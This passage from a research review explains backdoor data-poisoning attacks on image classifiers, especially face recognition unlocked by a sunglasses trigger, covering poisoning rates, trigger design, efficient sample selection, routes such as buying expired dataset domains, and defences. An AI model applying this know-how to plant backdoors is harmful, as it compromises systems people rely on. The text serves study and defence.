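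Pattern keys needed more samples. With blended injection and a random-noise key, 115 poisoned samples were enough for a success rate of over 97%. Chen and colleagues also tested a picture of purple sunglasses and one of black-framed reading glasses, both from the internet, in several sizes. The glasses needed fewer samples in most cases, but not all.

| Key | Appearance in training | Poisoned samples | Success rate |
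|---|---|---|---|
| One person's photograph | Whole image | 5 | 100% |
| Medium purple sunglasses | Opaque | 57 | About 90% |
| Medium black-framed glasses | Opaque | 57 | About 90% |
| Medium purple sunglasses | Faint (α = 0.2) | 57 | Above 90% |
| Medium black-framed glasses | Faint (α = 0.2) | 115 | 22.13% |
| Large black-framed glasses | Faint (α = 0.2) | 57 | 7.25% |
| Every pair they tried | Faint (α = 0.2) | 577 | Above 90% |

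Clean accuracy stayed between 97.5% and 98% for both accessory methods.

The attack is weakest with the black-framed glasses. At 7.25%, Chen and colleagues say, it almost fails, and they needed about ten times as many samples to bring the black frames up to the level of the sunglasses. They attribute this to the larger area that sunglasses cover around the eyes. Area must be part of the explanation, since a thin frame occupies very few pixels in an image 47 pixels wide. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the medium black frames worked about 90% of the time when they were opaque in training. The attack almost failed only when the pattern was both thin and faint, and the purple sunglasses worked just as well when they were faint.

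The poisoned samples are a much larger share of the target's images than of the whole training set. The 57 samples are well below 0.1% of the hundreds of thousands of training images, but they all carry the same name. The average person in the data had about 470 images, so the poisoned samples would make up at least a tenth of the images under an average target's name. For a target with only 100 images, they would make up more than a third.

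The training procedure preserved those proportions. Because some people had far more images than others, Chen and colleagues balanced the data by drawing 90 images of each person in every pass through the training set. If they drew clean and poisoned images in the same way, an average target's 90 would have included about ten faces in sunglasses. The five copies of one photograph would together have appeared about once per pass, and training lasted 450 passes.

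### The wrong glasses

An attacker would want only the chosen glasses to open the door. If other glasses worked too, the system would keep misidentifying employees who wear glasses as the director, and someone would investigate. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured the success rate with a wrong key. They put other glasses on the faces, left out images of the target, and counted how often the network still predicted the target label. They dropped the 0.85 threshold for this test so that low-confidence errors would count too. The rate was 0% for every method and every wrong key they tried.

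The network had therefore learned a more specific rule than "sunglasses mean the target", even though no poisoned sample showed someone in a different pair labelled with the correct name. The clean data may have taught it this distinction. A large collection of YouTube faces presumably includes people in glasses labelled with their own names, which would teach a network that glasses in general don't indicate who someone is. An office lock trained on ten people who never wear glasses would lack such examples and might respond to a wider range of eyewear.

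Despite the 0%, people who don't know the key may still be able to use a backdoor, as Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) argue in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*. They looked for substitute triggers for backdoored image classifiers, without the original trigger or the training data. A person inspected images that a computer had altered to mislead a noise-resistant version of the classifier, and picked out suspicious patches of colour. Triggers made from those patches worked at least as well as the original but did not work on clean classifiers, so the weakness came from the poisoning.

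The two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues tested glasses that they had not designed to activate the backdoor, whereas Sun and colleagues searched for patterns that would. The first result applies to a stranger trying on sunglasses at the office door, and the second to someone who has a copy of the lock's network. The search might not succeed against Chen and colleagues' own attacks, however. Sun and colleagues studied patch triggers and say that their method does not directly apply to blended ones. Opaque sunglasses are closer to a patch, but Sun and colleagues did not test them.

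### Three defences

Chen and colleagues tried three defences and judged all of them inadequate.

To detect the attack, Chen and colleagues first counted the images under each label, since the attacker adds all his samples to one. This failed because some people already had many more images than others in the clean data, so a few dozen extra for one person did not stand out. But the result depends on the dataset. If an office took exactly 50 photographs of each employee, 107 photographs of the director would be easy to notice.

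Next, they tried to remove unusual images by discarding the 5% of training images furthest from the average of the whole set. The filter removed no poisoned samples in either the instance key attack or the blended accessory attack. This is unsurprising, because a faint tint around the eyes barely changes an image's distance from the average. Lighting and background probably affect it much more.

The filter also ignored the labels, although the false label is the most conspicuous thing about a poisoned sample. Turner and colleagues tried a filter that does use labels, on photographs of objects with a small corner pattern as the trigger. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each label fitted the picture. The 300 worst fits included about 20 poisoned images, while a random 300 would have contained fewer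 than one on average. About 80 poisoned images would remain in the training set, but a person who found 20 mislabelled pictures with the same corner pattern would have good reason to look for more.

The most demanding test gave the defender a large amount of clean data. VGG-Face is a 38-layer network that other researchers had trained on 2.6 million images of 2,622 celebrities. Chen and colleagues kept its first 37 layers fixed and trained only a new final layer on the poisoned YouTube faces. The poisoned samples could therefore change how the network used the features it extracted from a face, but not the features themselves. The table compares the number of samples each attack needed on the two networks.

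| Key | DeepID, all layers poisoned | VGG-Face, last layer poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| One person's photograph | 5 samples, 100% | 5 samples, 100% |
| Random noise, blended | 115 samples, 97.43% | 11 samples, 99.86% |
| Hello Kitty cartoon, blended | 230 samples, 95.70% | 1,154 samples, 92.70% |
| Medium purple sunglasses, opaque | 57 samples, about 90% | 230 samples, 93.13% |
| Medium purple sunglasses, faint in training | 57 samples, above 90% | 1,154 samples, 95.12% |

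The pretrained layers made the cartoon and the sunglasses harder to implant and the random noise much easier. Chen and colleagues report this contrast without explaining it. A likely reason is that the final layer can only learn to respond to patterns that the earlier layers already register. Noise over the whole picture looks unlike anything in a collection of celebrity portraits and may produce a very distinctive signal. A good face-recognition network has to learn to ignore sunglasses, since it must recognise a celebrity with or without them.

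Chen and colleagues concluded that extra clean data is of limited help, which is fair when the poisoned samples come last in training. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) reversed the order in *Fine-Pruning*. They reproduced the sunglasses attack on DeepID with the same face dataset and reached a success rate of 100%. They then briefly continued training the network on clean images only. The success rate fell to 0%, and clean accuracy stayed at 97.8%.

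The same treatment was much less effective against two other backdoors. It reduced the success rate of an attack on speech recognition from 77% to 43.5%, and of an attack on road signs from 99.1% to 92.1%. The sunglasses backdoor was therefore unusually easy to remove this way, which Chen and colleagues' own defence experiments did not show.

### Getting samples into the training set

An attacker who knows nothing about the network still has to get his pictures into its training set. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry to find out how often this is possible. 71.6% said outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said the data was public. Only 4.7% gave outsiders access to both the training data and the finished model's inputs, which a backdoor attack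 requires.

These figures understate the risk in two ways. First, they cover only access by outsiders, and the colleague with the camera works for the company. Second, data that outsiders cannot access now may have come from a public source. Among participants whose training data was inaccessible, 10% had taken more than three quarters of it from public sources, although 47.1% had taken none.

Grosse and colleagues also criticise backdoor research for assuming that the attacker can alter too much of the data. In 20 of the 32 papers in an earlier review, the attacker tampered with 10% to 30% of the training set. This criticism does not apply to Chen and colleagues' attacks, since even the largest, with 1,154 samples, added no more than about 1% to the training data.

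For face recognition, *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) calls poisoning "frequently unrealistic" because access to the training data is often restricted. This objection concerns the part of the system that turns a face into a numerical description, which a company would usually get ready-made from a supplier. The VGG-Face experiment partly answers it, because the attack worked even though the attacker never touched the supplier's data. The attacker instead poisoned the pictures used to train the final layer, which in an office would be photographs of the staff.

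Outsiders may also be able to insert poisoned images. Many large image datasets are published only as lists of web addresses, each with a label or caption, and users download the pictures from those addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, point out that some of the listed websites will have closed, and that anyone who buys an abandoned domain can put any picture at the old address. They examined ten datasets, including three of faces labelled with names (PubFig, FaceScrub and VGG Face). For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset.

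Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack of this kind on a web-scale dataset. A simple remedy is for the publisher to list a cryptographic hash of each image (a short code that changes when the file does), so that users can detect a replacement. Six of the ten datasets adopted such checks after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers.

### Control over the labels

In Chen and colleagues' setting, the attacker chooses the label of every sample he adds. Later researchers have questioned this assumption more than any of the others. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) argues that it may not hold when human annotators or a trusted process supply the labels. If the colleague hands in his photographs without names and somebody else labels them, the accountant in sunglasses gets the label "accountant", the receptionist in the same sunglasses gets "receptionist", and the network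 learns that the sunglasses don't predict the label.

The attacker could keep the labels correct by adding sunglasses only to photographs of the director. Turner and colleagues tested the equivalent on their object photographs, and it failed. Even at a poisoning rate of 25%, the success rate passed 50% for only one target class. They argue that the network can already recognise a correctly labelled picture from its contents, so it has little need for the trigger. Successful clean-label attacks must also alter the pictures in other ways.

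Chen and colleagues put a lot of effort into keys that a person would not notice in the training images, and the faint sunglasses work well for this. But the poisoned images still have the wrong labels, so the faint pattern protects the attacker only from an inspector who looks at the pictures without checking the labels. An inspector who checks both can still notice that a photograph of the accountant is labeled "director", even without seeing the glasses.

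The web-address attack shows that an attacker can sometimes create false labels without being able to edit the labels. The buyer of an abandoned domain cannot change the dataset's list, but he can look for addresses already listed under the target's name and put someone else's face there, so that the new image carries the target's name. The difficulty is finding enough of these addresses, because they must be listed under one particular person's name and be on domains for sale.

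The share of false labels that get through depends on who checks them. The 2025 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* still calls the dirty-label approach the canonical one, and notes that false labels can escape manual inspection in very large datasets and in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on data they keep private.

Wrong labels are also harder to spot on faces than on most pictures. Anyone can see that a frog has been mislabeled as a bird, the kind of error in Turner and colleagues' poisoned samples, but few people could tell which of 1,283 strangers appears in a small picture of someone in sunglasses. In a ten-person office, though, anyone who opened the director's folder would notice a picture of the accountant.

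## How a network learns one trigger for every input

A network learns a backdoor the same way it learns everything else. The trigger becomes part of the learned rule because it is the one feature all the poisoned samples share.

### What the poisoned samples have in common

Suppose the colleague with the camera has poisoned photographs of the nine people other than the director. The faces, backgrounds and lighting vary, but everyone wears the same purple sunglasses and every label is "director".

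A simplified network shows what training does with these pictures. Its early layers turn a photograph x into a list of features, where φ_j(x) is 1 if feature j is present and 0 if it is not. One feature might be the accountant's face, and another the sunglasses. The last layer gives each name k a score by adding up weights:

s_k(x) = Σ_j w_kj φ_j(x)

The network converts these scores into probabilities p_k(x), and training raises the probability of the label on each example. With the usual loss function, one training step on a photograph x with label y changes each weight by

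Δw_kj = step size × (1[y = k] − p_k(x)) × φ_j(x)

Here 1[y = k] is 1 if k is the label and 0 otherwise. Every feature in the picture therefore gains weight towards the picture's label and loses weight towards the others.

The weight from the accountant's face to "director" stays small because poisoned photographs of the accountant raise it and clean ones lower it. The weight from the sunglasses to "director" rises with every poisoned photograph, whoever is in it, and if nobody wears the sunglasses in the clean data, nothing lowers it. It grows until the network gives "director" a probability near 1 on the poisoned samples, when the term in brackets is close to zero. By then the sunglasses add enough to outweigh any of the nine faces. They add the same amount whoever wears them, so the trigger also works on people who were never in the poisoned samples.

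In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues measured this build-up in real networks. They put a small red square on a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave them all the same target label. They then trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data, so the number of poisoned images varied from network to network. When a network was tested on images with the square that were not in its training half, the target label's lead over the other labels rose steadily with the number of poisoned images in training. On clean images, the correct label's lead stayed flat.

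The rise stops once the training set contains enough poisoned images. In one attack that poisoned 5% of the data, networks trained on random halves of the data already had so many poisoned images that a few more made no difference. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained on random 30% subsets instead, each additional poisoned image mattered again. The formula above behaves the same way, since a sample the network already labels "director" with near certainty hardly changes the weights.

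### Filters and neurons that respond to the trigger

The simplified network starts with a feature for sunglasses, but a real network has to learn one. Gu and colleagues looked for a learned trigger feature inside BadNets.

In the digit networks, some of the 16 first-layer filters seemed to respond only to the trigger, whether it was a single pixel or a pattern. Each filter is a five-by-five grid of weights that slides across the image and responds to matching patches.

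The road-sign networks had no such filters. Gu and colleagues think this is partly because the signs and their stickers appear at many sizes and angles, so the network may need several layers to detect the sticker. They did find three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the final stage that scans the image with filters) that became active only when the sticker was present. The sticker did not affect the layer's other neurons. To test whether the three groups mattered, they amplified them and then retrained the network on Swedish signs. Accuracy fell further on signs with the sticker than on clean signs, so the neurons were helping to cause the misclassifications.

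The filters come from the all-to-all attack on digits, and the neurons come from the attack that gives each triggered sign a random wrong label, so neither network was all-to-one. The evidence covers how a network detects a trigger, which every label rule requires, but not how an all-to-one network turns that detection into one fixed label. The simplest possibility is the one in the formula, a direct link from the detector to the target label's score.

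### Why clean validation misses the backdoor

Gu and colleagues checked that the corner with the trigger was dark in every clean digit. The dark corner also explains why a user with only clean images cannot find the backdoor. A neuron that reads the corner pixel multiplies the pixel's value by a weight w. On a clean digit the value is 0, so the product is 0 whatever w is. Two networks that differ only in w therefore give identical answers on every clean digit, and collecting more clean digits will not reveal the difference.

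In a convolutional network this is only approximately true, because a filter that detects the trigger also slides over the rest of the digit and may respond weakly there. Training can compensate for these weak responses, since any mistakes they cause on clean samples increase the loss.

If a few test images contain the trigger, the effect on accuracy is tiny. Suppose 2 photographs in a test set of 10,000 show someone in the purple sunglasses. If the backdoor causes the network to misclassify both, accuracy falls by 0.02 percentage points.

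Clean accuracy is a poor indicator of how well a backdoor attack has worked. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) attacked NasNet, an image classifier, with four triggers on CIFAR-10. The average success rate ranged from 6% to 74% depending on the trigger, while clean accuracy was always 92% or 93%. Testing on held-out images from the poisoned dataset doesn't expose the backdoor either, because the poisoned images among them carry the target label, and a backdoored network scores higher on those than a clean network would.

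### A push against a margin

A small numerical example shows when a learned trigger succeeds. The numbers are illustrative and come from no experiment. For a clean input x with true label y, let the margin be the true label's lead over the target:

m(x) = s_y(x) − s_t(x)

Suppose the trigger adds a fixed push b to the target's score and leaves the other scores alone. If the true label had the highest score before, the target overtakes it exactly when b is greater than m(x), so the attack success rate is

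Pr[ m(x) < b | y ≠ t ]

Now let the margins follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

| Mean margin | Push | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 97.7% |
| 4 | 4.2 | 57.9% |
| 3 | 4.2 | 88.5% |

In the first row, the push is two standard deviations above the mean margin, so it overcomes 97.7% of normally distributed margins. A push of 4.2 is 0.2 standard deviations above the mean and overcomes little more than half of them. If the mean margin falls to 3, the same push is 1.2 standard deviations above it and works on most inputs again.

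The success rate does not fall in proportion to the push. Cutting the push by 30%, from 6 to 4.2, lowers the success rate by about 40 percentage points. The same 30% cut from 9 leaves a push of 6.3, which still works on 98.9% of inputs. A success rate near 100% is therefore a poor measure of how much a trigger can be weakened and still work.

Clean accuracy barely changes when the margins shrink. About 0.003% of clean inputs have a negative margin and are misclassified as the target when the mean is 4, and about 0.13% when the mean is 3. An attacker measuring the trigger's success rate would therefore notice the difference between the last two rows much sooner than engineers measuring clean accuracy. The example also fits the Purdue result on faces, where a faint trigger worked far better on strangers, whom the network recognised only weakly, than on people it was trained to recognise.

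In real networks, the trigger raises the target label's score by different amounts for different inputs. An opaque sticker can also lower the true label's score by covering part of the image that the network uses to classify it, as the yellow square on road signs seems to have done.

### The distance between clean and triggered data

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) examines how well any learning method can do with poisoned data, rather than how a network works internally. Its setting has two labels, 0 and 1, with 0 as the target. Each training example is poisoned with probability ρ. To poison an example, the attacker adds a fixed vector η, the trigger, to the input and sets the label to 0 whatever the true class.

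Around any point x, the learner sees a mixture of clean and triggered inputs. If c(x) is the density of clean inputs at x, the density of triggered inputs there is c(x − η), and the poisoned share of the training examples near x is

ρ c(x − η) / [ (1 − ρ) c(x) + ρ c(x − η) ]

If the poisoning rate ρ is 1%, poisoned samples make up 1% of the examples wherever the clean and triggered distributions have equal density, and the learner predicts the clean label. Where the triggered density is a thousand times the clean density, poisoned samples make up 91% of the examples, and the learner predicts the target label. The learner can fit both sets of labels only if triggered inputs fall where clean inputs almost never do.

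The main theorem puts a number on this. Let R_clean and R_trig be the poisoned model's average error in estimating label probabilities on clean and on triggered inputs. Let R_mix be its error on the poisoned data treated as an ordinary learning problem, which for many methods shrinks to zero as the training set grows. Then

R_clean ≤ R_mix / (1 − ρ) + C [ H / (1 − ρ) ]^α

R_trig ≤ R_mix / ρ + C [ H / ρ ]^α

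H measures the overlap as the probability that a clean input lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average along the trigger's direction, using the class with the higher probability. The constants C and α depend on how the error is measured. The theorem requires the trigger to be at least four times as long as the gap between the two class averages along the trigger's direction.

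When ρ is 1%, dividing a term by 1 − ρ multiplies it by about 1.01, while dividing it by ρ multiplies it by 100. An overlap too small to matter for clean inputs can therefore make the guarantee for triggered inputs useless. Wang, Kundu and colleagues also prove lower bounds showing that a substantial overlap does weaken the attack, and that this effect is not just an artifact of loose upper bounds.

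Two further theorems describe how large a trigger has to be. Here an attack succeeds if, as the training set grows, both errors shrink as fast as the error of a model trained on clean data. If the clean data in each class follow a normal distribution that varies in every direction, the best trigger of a given length points in the direction of least variation. Its length has to grow like √(ln n), where n is the number of training examples, so going from a thousand examples to a million requires a trigger only about 40% longer.

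If the clean data do not vary at all in some direction, a trigger in that direction succeeds however small it is. The corner of an MNIST image meets this condition because its value is always 0 in clean images, as Gu and colleagues confirmed six years before this theorem. But the theorem guarantees success only in the limit of an infinitely large training set. In their own experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a square patch, Wang, Kundu and colleagues found that a brighter patch worked better.

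They also tested the theory on artificial two-dimensional data, with 100 training examples and a fifth of them poisoned. Longer triggers worked better, and the best direction was at right angles to the line between the two class averages. This agrees with the theory, but the data also varied least in that direction, so the test does not separate the effect of low variation from any effect of moving inputs away from both classes.

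The theory has other limits:

- The trigger adds the same vector to every input. With Chen and colleagues' glasses and blended patterns, the change depends on the face underneath. A bright pixel in an always-dark corner does fit the assumption.
- The poisoning rate stays fixed as the training set grows. Wang, Kundu and colleagues leave open what happens when it shrinks towards zero, although the most worrying attacks use a few dozen samples among hundreds of thousands.
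- Clean inputs of each class have to become rarer in every direction away from the class average. Photographs of one person, some with a beard and some without, might form two separate clusters.
- Nothing in the theory describes training itself, so it cannot say how quickly a network picks up the trigger or which samples teach it best.

### Backdoors and natural features

The statistical theory assumes that someone knows which data are clean, but a defender with a suspicious dataset knows only the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that examining the data more closely cannot solve this problem, because a trigger is just another feature and cannot be distinguished from natural features without assumptions about the data.

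They support the argument with examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and kept the correct label, "cat". A network trained on these images tended to classify other pictures as cats when someone added a hat to them. Hats also occur in ordinary photographs, so a detector that removed the altered images would have to treat an ordinary photograph of a cat in a hat as an attack too.

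In the other, they changed no training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph made an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". This example is a little less persuasive because the altered photograph does contain a tennis ball, so the label is partly right. They also cite stronger evidence from earlier work, which found that adding antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures of other things makes networks more likely to label them "deer".

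Suppose the director of an office is the only person who wears purple sunglasses to work. An unaltered training set would then show the sunglasses only on the director, and a network might learn to recognize the director by them. An attacker could produce identical files by pasting the same sunglasses onto the director's photographs. Identical files lead to the same network, so no test of the data or the network could show whether an attacker had altered the photographs.

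The argument is strongest when the labels are correct, as in the hat example. In a dirty-label attack, an inspector who knows the staff can spot the false labels, but only by using outside knowledge of the correct labels, which is an assumption in Khaddaj and colleagues' sense. They argue that every defence depends on some assumption, stated or not, and fails against attacks that violate it. They do not claim that backdoors are undetectable.

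Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as the amount by which one more training example with that feature raises the network's average margin on other examples with it. If g(k) is the average margin when k training examples have the feature, then

strength at k = g(k + 1) − g(k)

An effective backdoor must be strong at some number of poisoned samples. The trigger does almost nothing when training includes none of them and works when it includes all of them, so the margin must rise steeply somewhere in between. Natural features could in principle be stronger, but the researchers argue that those features would then make better triggers than the attacker's.

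The assumption held in seven of the eight attacks they checked. It failed in the 5% attack described earlier, where the effect had already levelled off, but using smaller samples of the data solved the problem. They then removed the images that their method linked to the strongest feature and retrained. This raised accuracy on triggered images from between 11% and 76%, depending on the attack, to between 83% and 85% for all eight. The method required training 100,000 networks for each attack.

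### Which samples carry the trigger

If a network learns the trigger because varied samples share it, the variety of the samples should matter. Truong and colleagues compared poisoned images from a single source class with the same number drawn from all classes except the target. In both cases, they replaced 10% of the target class's images with poisoned ones and kept the clean original of each poisoned image in the training set under its true label. The network therefore trained on each of these pictures with and without the trigger, and only the trigger could explain the different labels.

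| Network | Dataset | Success, one source class | Success, many source classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Flowers | 54% | 72% |
| NasNet | Flowers | 37% | 71% |
| NasNet-Mobile | Flowers | 13% | 35% |
| ResNet50 | CIFAR-10 | 58% | 97% |
| NasNet | CIFAR-10 | 27% | 73% |
| NasNet-Mobile | CIFAR-10 | 40% | 85% |

Using many source classes worked better than using one in every comparison. Truong and colleagues suggest that a network learns the trigger more easily when it appears on many classes that all map to one target. If the poisoned samples all come from one class, such as frogs, at least two rules fit them: "the trigger means the target" and "the trigger on a frog means the target". A network that learns the second rule would not necessarily classify a truck with the trigger as the target.

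The meaning of the middle column depends on which classes they tested after poisoning only one, which they do not state. If they tested all nine other CIFAR-10 classes, a network with the narrow rule could have scored only about 11%, so the actual scores of 27% to 58% would mean that the trigger partly worked on classes that had never carried it in training. If they tested only the source class, the low scores would mean that the networks had trouble learning the trigger at all.

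Poisoned samples also differ in how much they contribute to the backdoor. Li, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks*, tracked "forgetting events", in which a network labels a training sample correctly and later gets it wrong. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the network forgot about 38% of the poisoned samples at least once. Those samples contributed most to the backdoor, as the formula for the weights would suggest, because a sample that the network already fits well has little effect. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a selection method based partly on forgetting raised the attack's success rate from 87.1% to 92.3%.

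Li, Xia and colleagues also found that an image useful with one trigger was not necessarily useful with another. Its usefulness depended on the combination of image and trigger, which is more evidence that the push is not really constant.

In *Diversity Matters*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied much smaller attacks, with 20 poisoned images among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. With a patch trigger, choosing the 20 at random gave an average success rate of 81.2%. Choosing them to represent the range of non-target images, as measured by the features of a separate pretrained network, gave 98.3%.

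Part of the gain came from the mix of classes. When Yang and colleagues picked images at random but kept the same number from each class as in their own selection, the success rate was about 6 points higher than with a fully random choice and about 11 points lower than with their method. Variety within classes therefore seems to account for more of the gain than variety between them. Li, Xia and colleagues had likewise concluded that the class mix of their selected samples reflected the samples' efficiency rather than causing it.

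One alternative method selected for variety, making sure that even the most unusual images had a poisoned sample close to them, and it succeeded only about 51% of the time. With so few samples, covering the kinds of image that occur often seems to work better. The choice of target class also made a large difference. With frogs as the target, random selection succeeded only about 45% of the time and the method of Yang and colleagues about 89%, which was that method's lowest rate for any target.

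### One target label and several

An all-to-one backdoor is also easier to learn than one with several target labels. In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) used the same white square on CIFAR-10 and varied only the number of targets. They mapped each class to the next one when there were ten targets, and assigned classes to targets at random when there were two or five.

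| Target labels | Success, 0.2% poisoned | Success, 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.8% | 97.4% |
| 2 | Below 72% | 89.2% |
| 5 | 50.7% | 87.6% |
| 10 | 43.8% | 86.7% |

Wang, Tian and colleagues attribute the gap to an extra step, in which the network has to recognise the input before it can select the target, as in the all-to-all attack on digits. An attack with a single target doesn't need this step.

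No fixed set of pushes can produce an all-to-all attack. Suppose the trigger adds a push b_k to the score of each class k, the same for every input. Turning class 0 into class 1 requires b_1 > b_0, turning class 1 into class 2 requires b_2 > b_1, and so on up to b_9. But turning class 9 into class 0 requires b_0 > b_9, which is impossible given the other inequalities. The network therefore has to make the push depend on what the input shows. An all-to-one attack only needs b_t, the push for the target class, to be much larger than the rest.

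Another possible explanation is that multiple targets divide the poisoned samples among them. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, there are 100 poisoned images, or about 10 for each of ten targets. This probably contributes, since the gap between one target and ten shrinks from 44 points to 11 when the poisoning rate rises to 5%. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because at 5% the ten targets have about 250 poisoned images each and the success rate is 86.7%, while a single target reached 87.8% with 100 images in total.

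Success also depends on which classes are assigned to which target. Wang, Tian and colleagues found that it improved when similar classes, such as cats and dogs, shared a target that looked very different from them. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, this raised the success rate with ten targets by an average of 25.8 points over random assignment. On CIFAR-10 with ten targets, each class has its own target, so only the choice of target could help, and the average gain was 5.8 points.

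## When the trigger at test time differs from the one in training

Chen and colleagues offer an explanation for why an instance key works even on noisy copies of the photograph that were not in the training set. A large network can fit its training data almost perfectly, and a network that does so is usually accurate on new samples from the same distribution. The attacker draws both the poisoned samples and the test inputs from Σ(k), the set of noisy versions of one photograph. If the network labels the poisoned samples as the director, it should label the test inputs the same way.

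This fits the result for the instance key, which succeeded on every test image. But Chen and colleagues' results with pattern keys show that attackers can't rely on the rule this suggests, which is to make the trigger at test time match the one in training as closely as possible.

### Blend ratios that do not match

In blended injection, the blend ratio sets how visible the key is in the face image. Chen and colleagues used one ratio for the poisoned training samples and tested the trained network at several others. These are the success rates for the random-noise pattern.

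| Ratio in training | Poisoned samples | Tested at 0.1 | Tested at 0.2 | Tested at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 115 | 3.38% | 38.48% | 68.88% |
| 0.1 | 577 | 27.96% | 85.92% | 99.87% |
| 0.1 | 1,154 | 44.90% | 95.63% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 115 | 1.83% | 53.74% | 97.43% |
| 0.2 | 577 | 6.80% | 75.02% | 99.97% |
| 0.2 | 1,154 | 14.17% | 93.15% | 100% |

With 115 samples at a ratio of 0.2, the attack works on about half the faces when the test ratio is also 0.2. It almost always fails when the test ratio is 0.1 and almost always works when it is 0.5.

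The attack can also fail when the poisoned samples and test inputs come from the same distribution. When both blend ratios are 0.1, it works on 3.38% of faces with 115 poisoned samples and on fewer than half with ten times as many. The instance-key attack was easier because the photograph under the noise never changed, so five copies represented the whole set well. At a blend ratio of 0.1, the face makes up nine tenths of every picture and is different each time. Some of the failures may also be cases where the model predicted the target label with a probability below the 0.85 threshold.

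The best training ratio for a given test ratio depends on the number of samples. At a test ratio of 0.2, training at 0.2 does better than training at 0.1 with 115 samples (53.74% against 38.48%), but worse with 577 (75.02% against 85.92%). A faint pattern seems to be harder to learn, but a network that has learned it responds to weaker traces of it.

The cartoon pattern, Hello Kitty, worked at even lower ratios. With 577 training samples blended at 0.02, the attack succeeded 99.89% of the time at a test ratio of 0.2. A ratio of 0.02 changes each pixel by at most about 5 on the 0 to 255 scale. But when Chen and colleagues doubled the number of these samples, clean accuracy was 95.59%, the lowest in the blended tests, compared with 97.83% for the unpoisoned network. This drop is plausible because a sample poisoned at this ratio is almost an ordinary face labeled as the wrong person.

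### Why stronger triggers usually work

A simplified calculation explains why the direction matters. Suppose the trigger has intensity T in training and I at test time, and that the network multiplies the intensity by a weight w to get the push towards the target label. Training raises w until the push is large enough to fit the poisoned samples. Call that push b. Then w is about b/T, and

push at test time = b × I / T

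A trigger at half its training intensity gives half the push. In the earlier example with a mean margin of 4 and a push of 6, halving the intensity would cut the success rate from 97.7% to 15.9%, and doubling it would raise the rate to almost 100%.

The calculation assumes enough poisoned samples for the push to reach b, and 115 samples at a ratio of 0.1 were evidently too few. It also leaves out an advantage that blending gives the attacker. At a ratio of 0.5, the face is half as strong as in the original photograph, so the correct name probably gets a lower score as well.

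### Triggers that move or change colour

Blend ratios change only the strength of a trigger. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) also changed its position. They poisoned a quarter of the CIFAR-10 training set with a black and grey square, three pixels wide, in the bottom right corner. Two standard networks trained on this data gave the target label to every test image with the square in that corner.

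Li and colleagues moved the square by two or three pixels, less than a tenth of the width of the 32-pixel-wide images, and the attack's success rate fell below 50%.

In a separate test, Li and colleagues left the square in place and changed its grey pixels from 128, their value in training, to other values between 0 and 255. Success fell sharply as the pixels became darker but stayed the same as they became brighter. They conclude that the attack is sensitive to the trigger's appearance, but their results support the narrower claim that it succeeds less often when the trigger is weaker, which agrees with the blend ratio results.

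The sensitivity to position may come partly from how Li and colleagues prepared the data. Engineers often shift or crop training images at random so that a network learns to recognise objects anywhere in the picture. Li and colleagues did this before they added the square, so the square covered the same pixels in every poisoned image. If an attacker had poisoned the dataset before engineers cropped the images, as could happen in Chen and colleagues' setting, the square would have moved around in training too.

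Li and colleagues based a defence on this weakness. Before the network classifies an image, the defender either mirrors it or shrinks it by a few pixels and fills the gap with a black border placed at random. They also tested a countermeasure in which the attacker randomly applies the same kinds of change to the poisoned images during training. The table shows success rates for VGG-19, one of the two networks. The clean-label attack is from Turner and colleagues.

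| Attack | Unchanged | Mirrored | Shrunk by 2 pixels | Shrunk by 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque square | 100% | 1.1% | 22.7% | 1.6% |
| Opaque square, varied in training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Faint square | 100% | 0.9% | 40.8% | 1.8% |
| Faint square, varied in training | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Clean-label attack | 95.6% | 95.7% | 67.1% | 3.7% |
| Clean-label attack, varied in training | 86.0% | 86.3% | 97.2% | 90.9% |

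Mirroring has no effect on the clean-label attack because its trigger is symmetrical and looks the same afterwards. This indicates that mirroring defeats the other attacks by moving the trigger rather than by disturbing the image more generally.

The drop between shrinking by two pixels and by four also fits this explanation. If every placement of the border is equally likely, the trigger stays in its corner one time in nine after shrinking by two pixels and one time in 25 after shrinking by four. Mirroring reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, and shrinking by four pixels reduced it by 2.5 to 4.3 points.

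Varying the trigger in training restores the attack almost completely. But Li and colleagues tested these networks with the same kinds of change that they had used in training, so the varied triggers were no longer a shift and should work under the same-distribution explanation. Varying the trigger also lowered the clean-label attack's success on unchanged images from 95.6% to 86.0%. Li and colleagues suggest that this attack had too few poisoned images for the network to learn a varying trigger.

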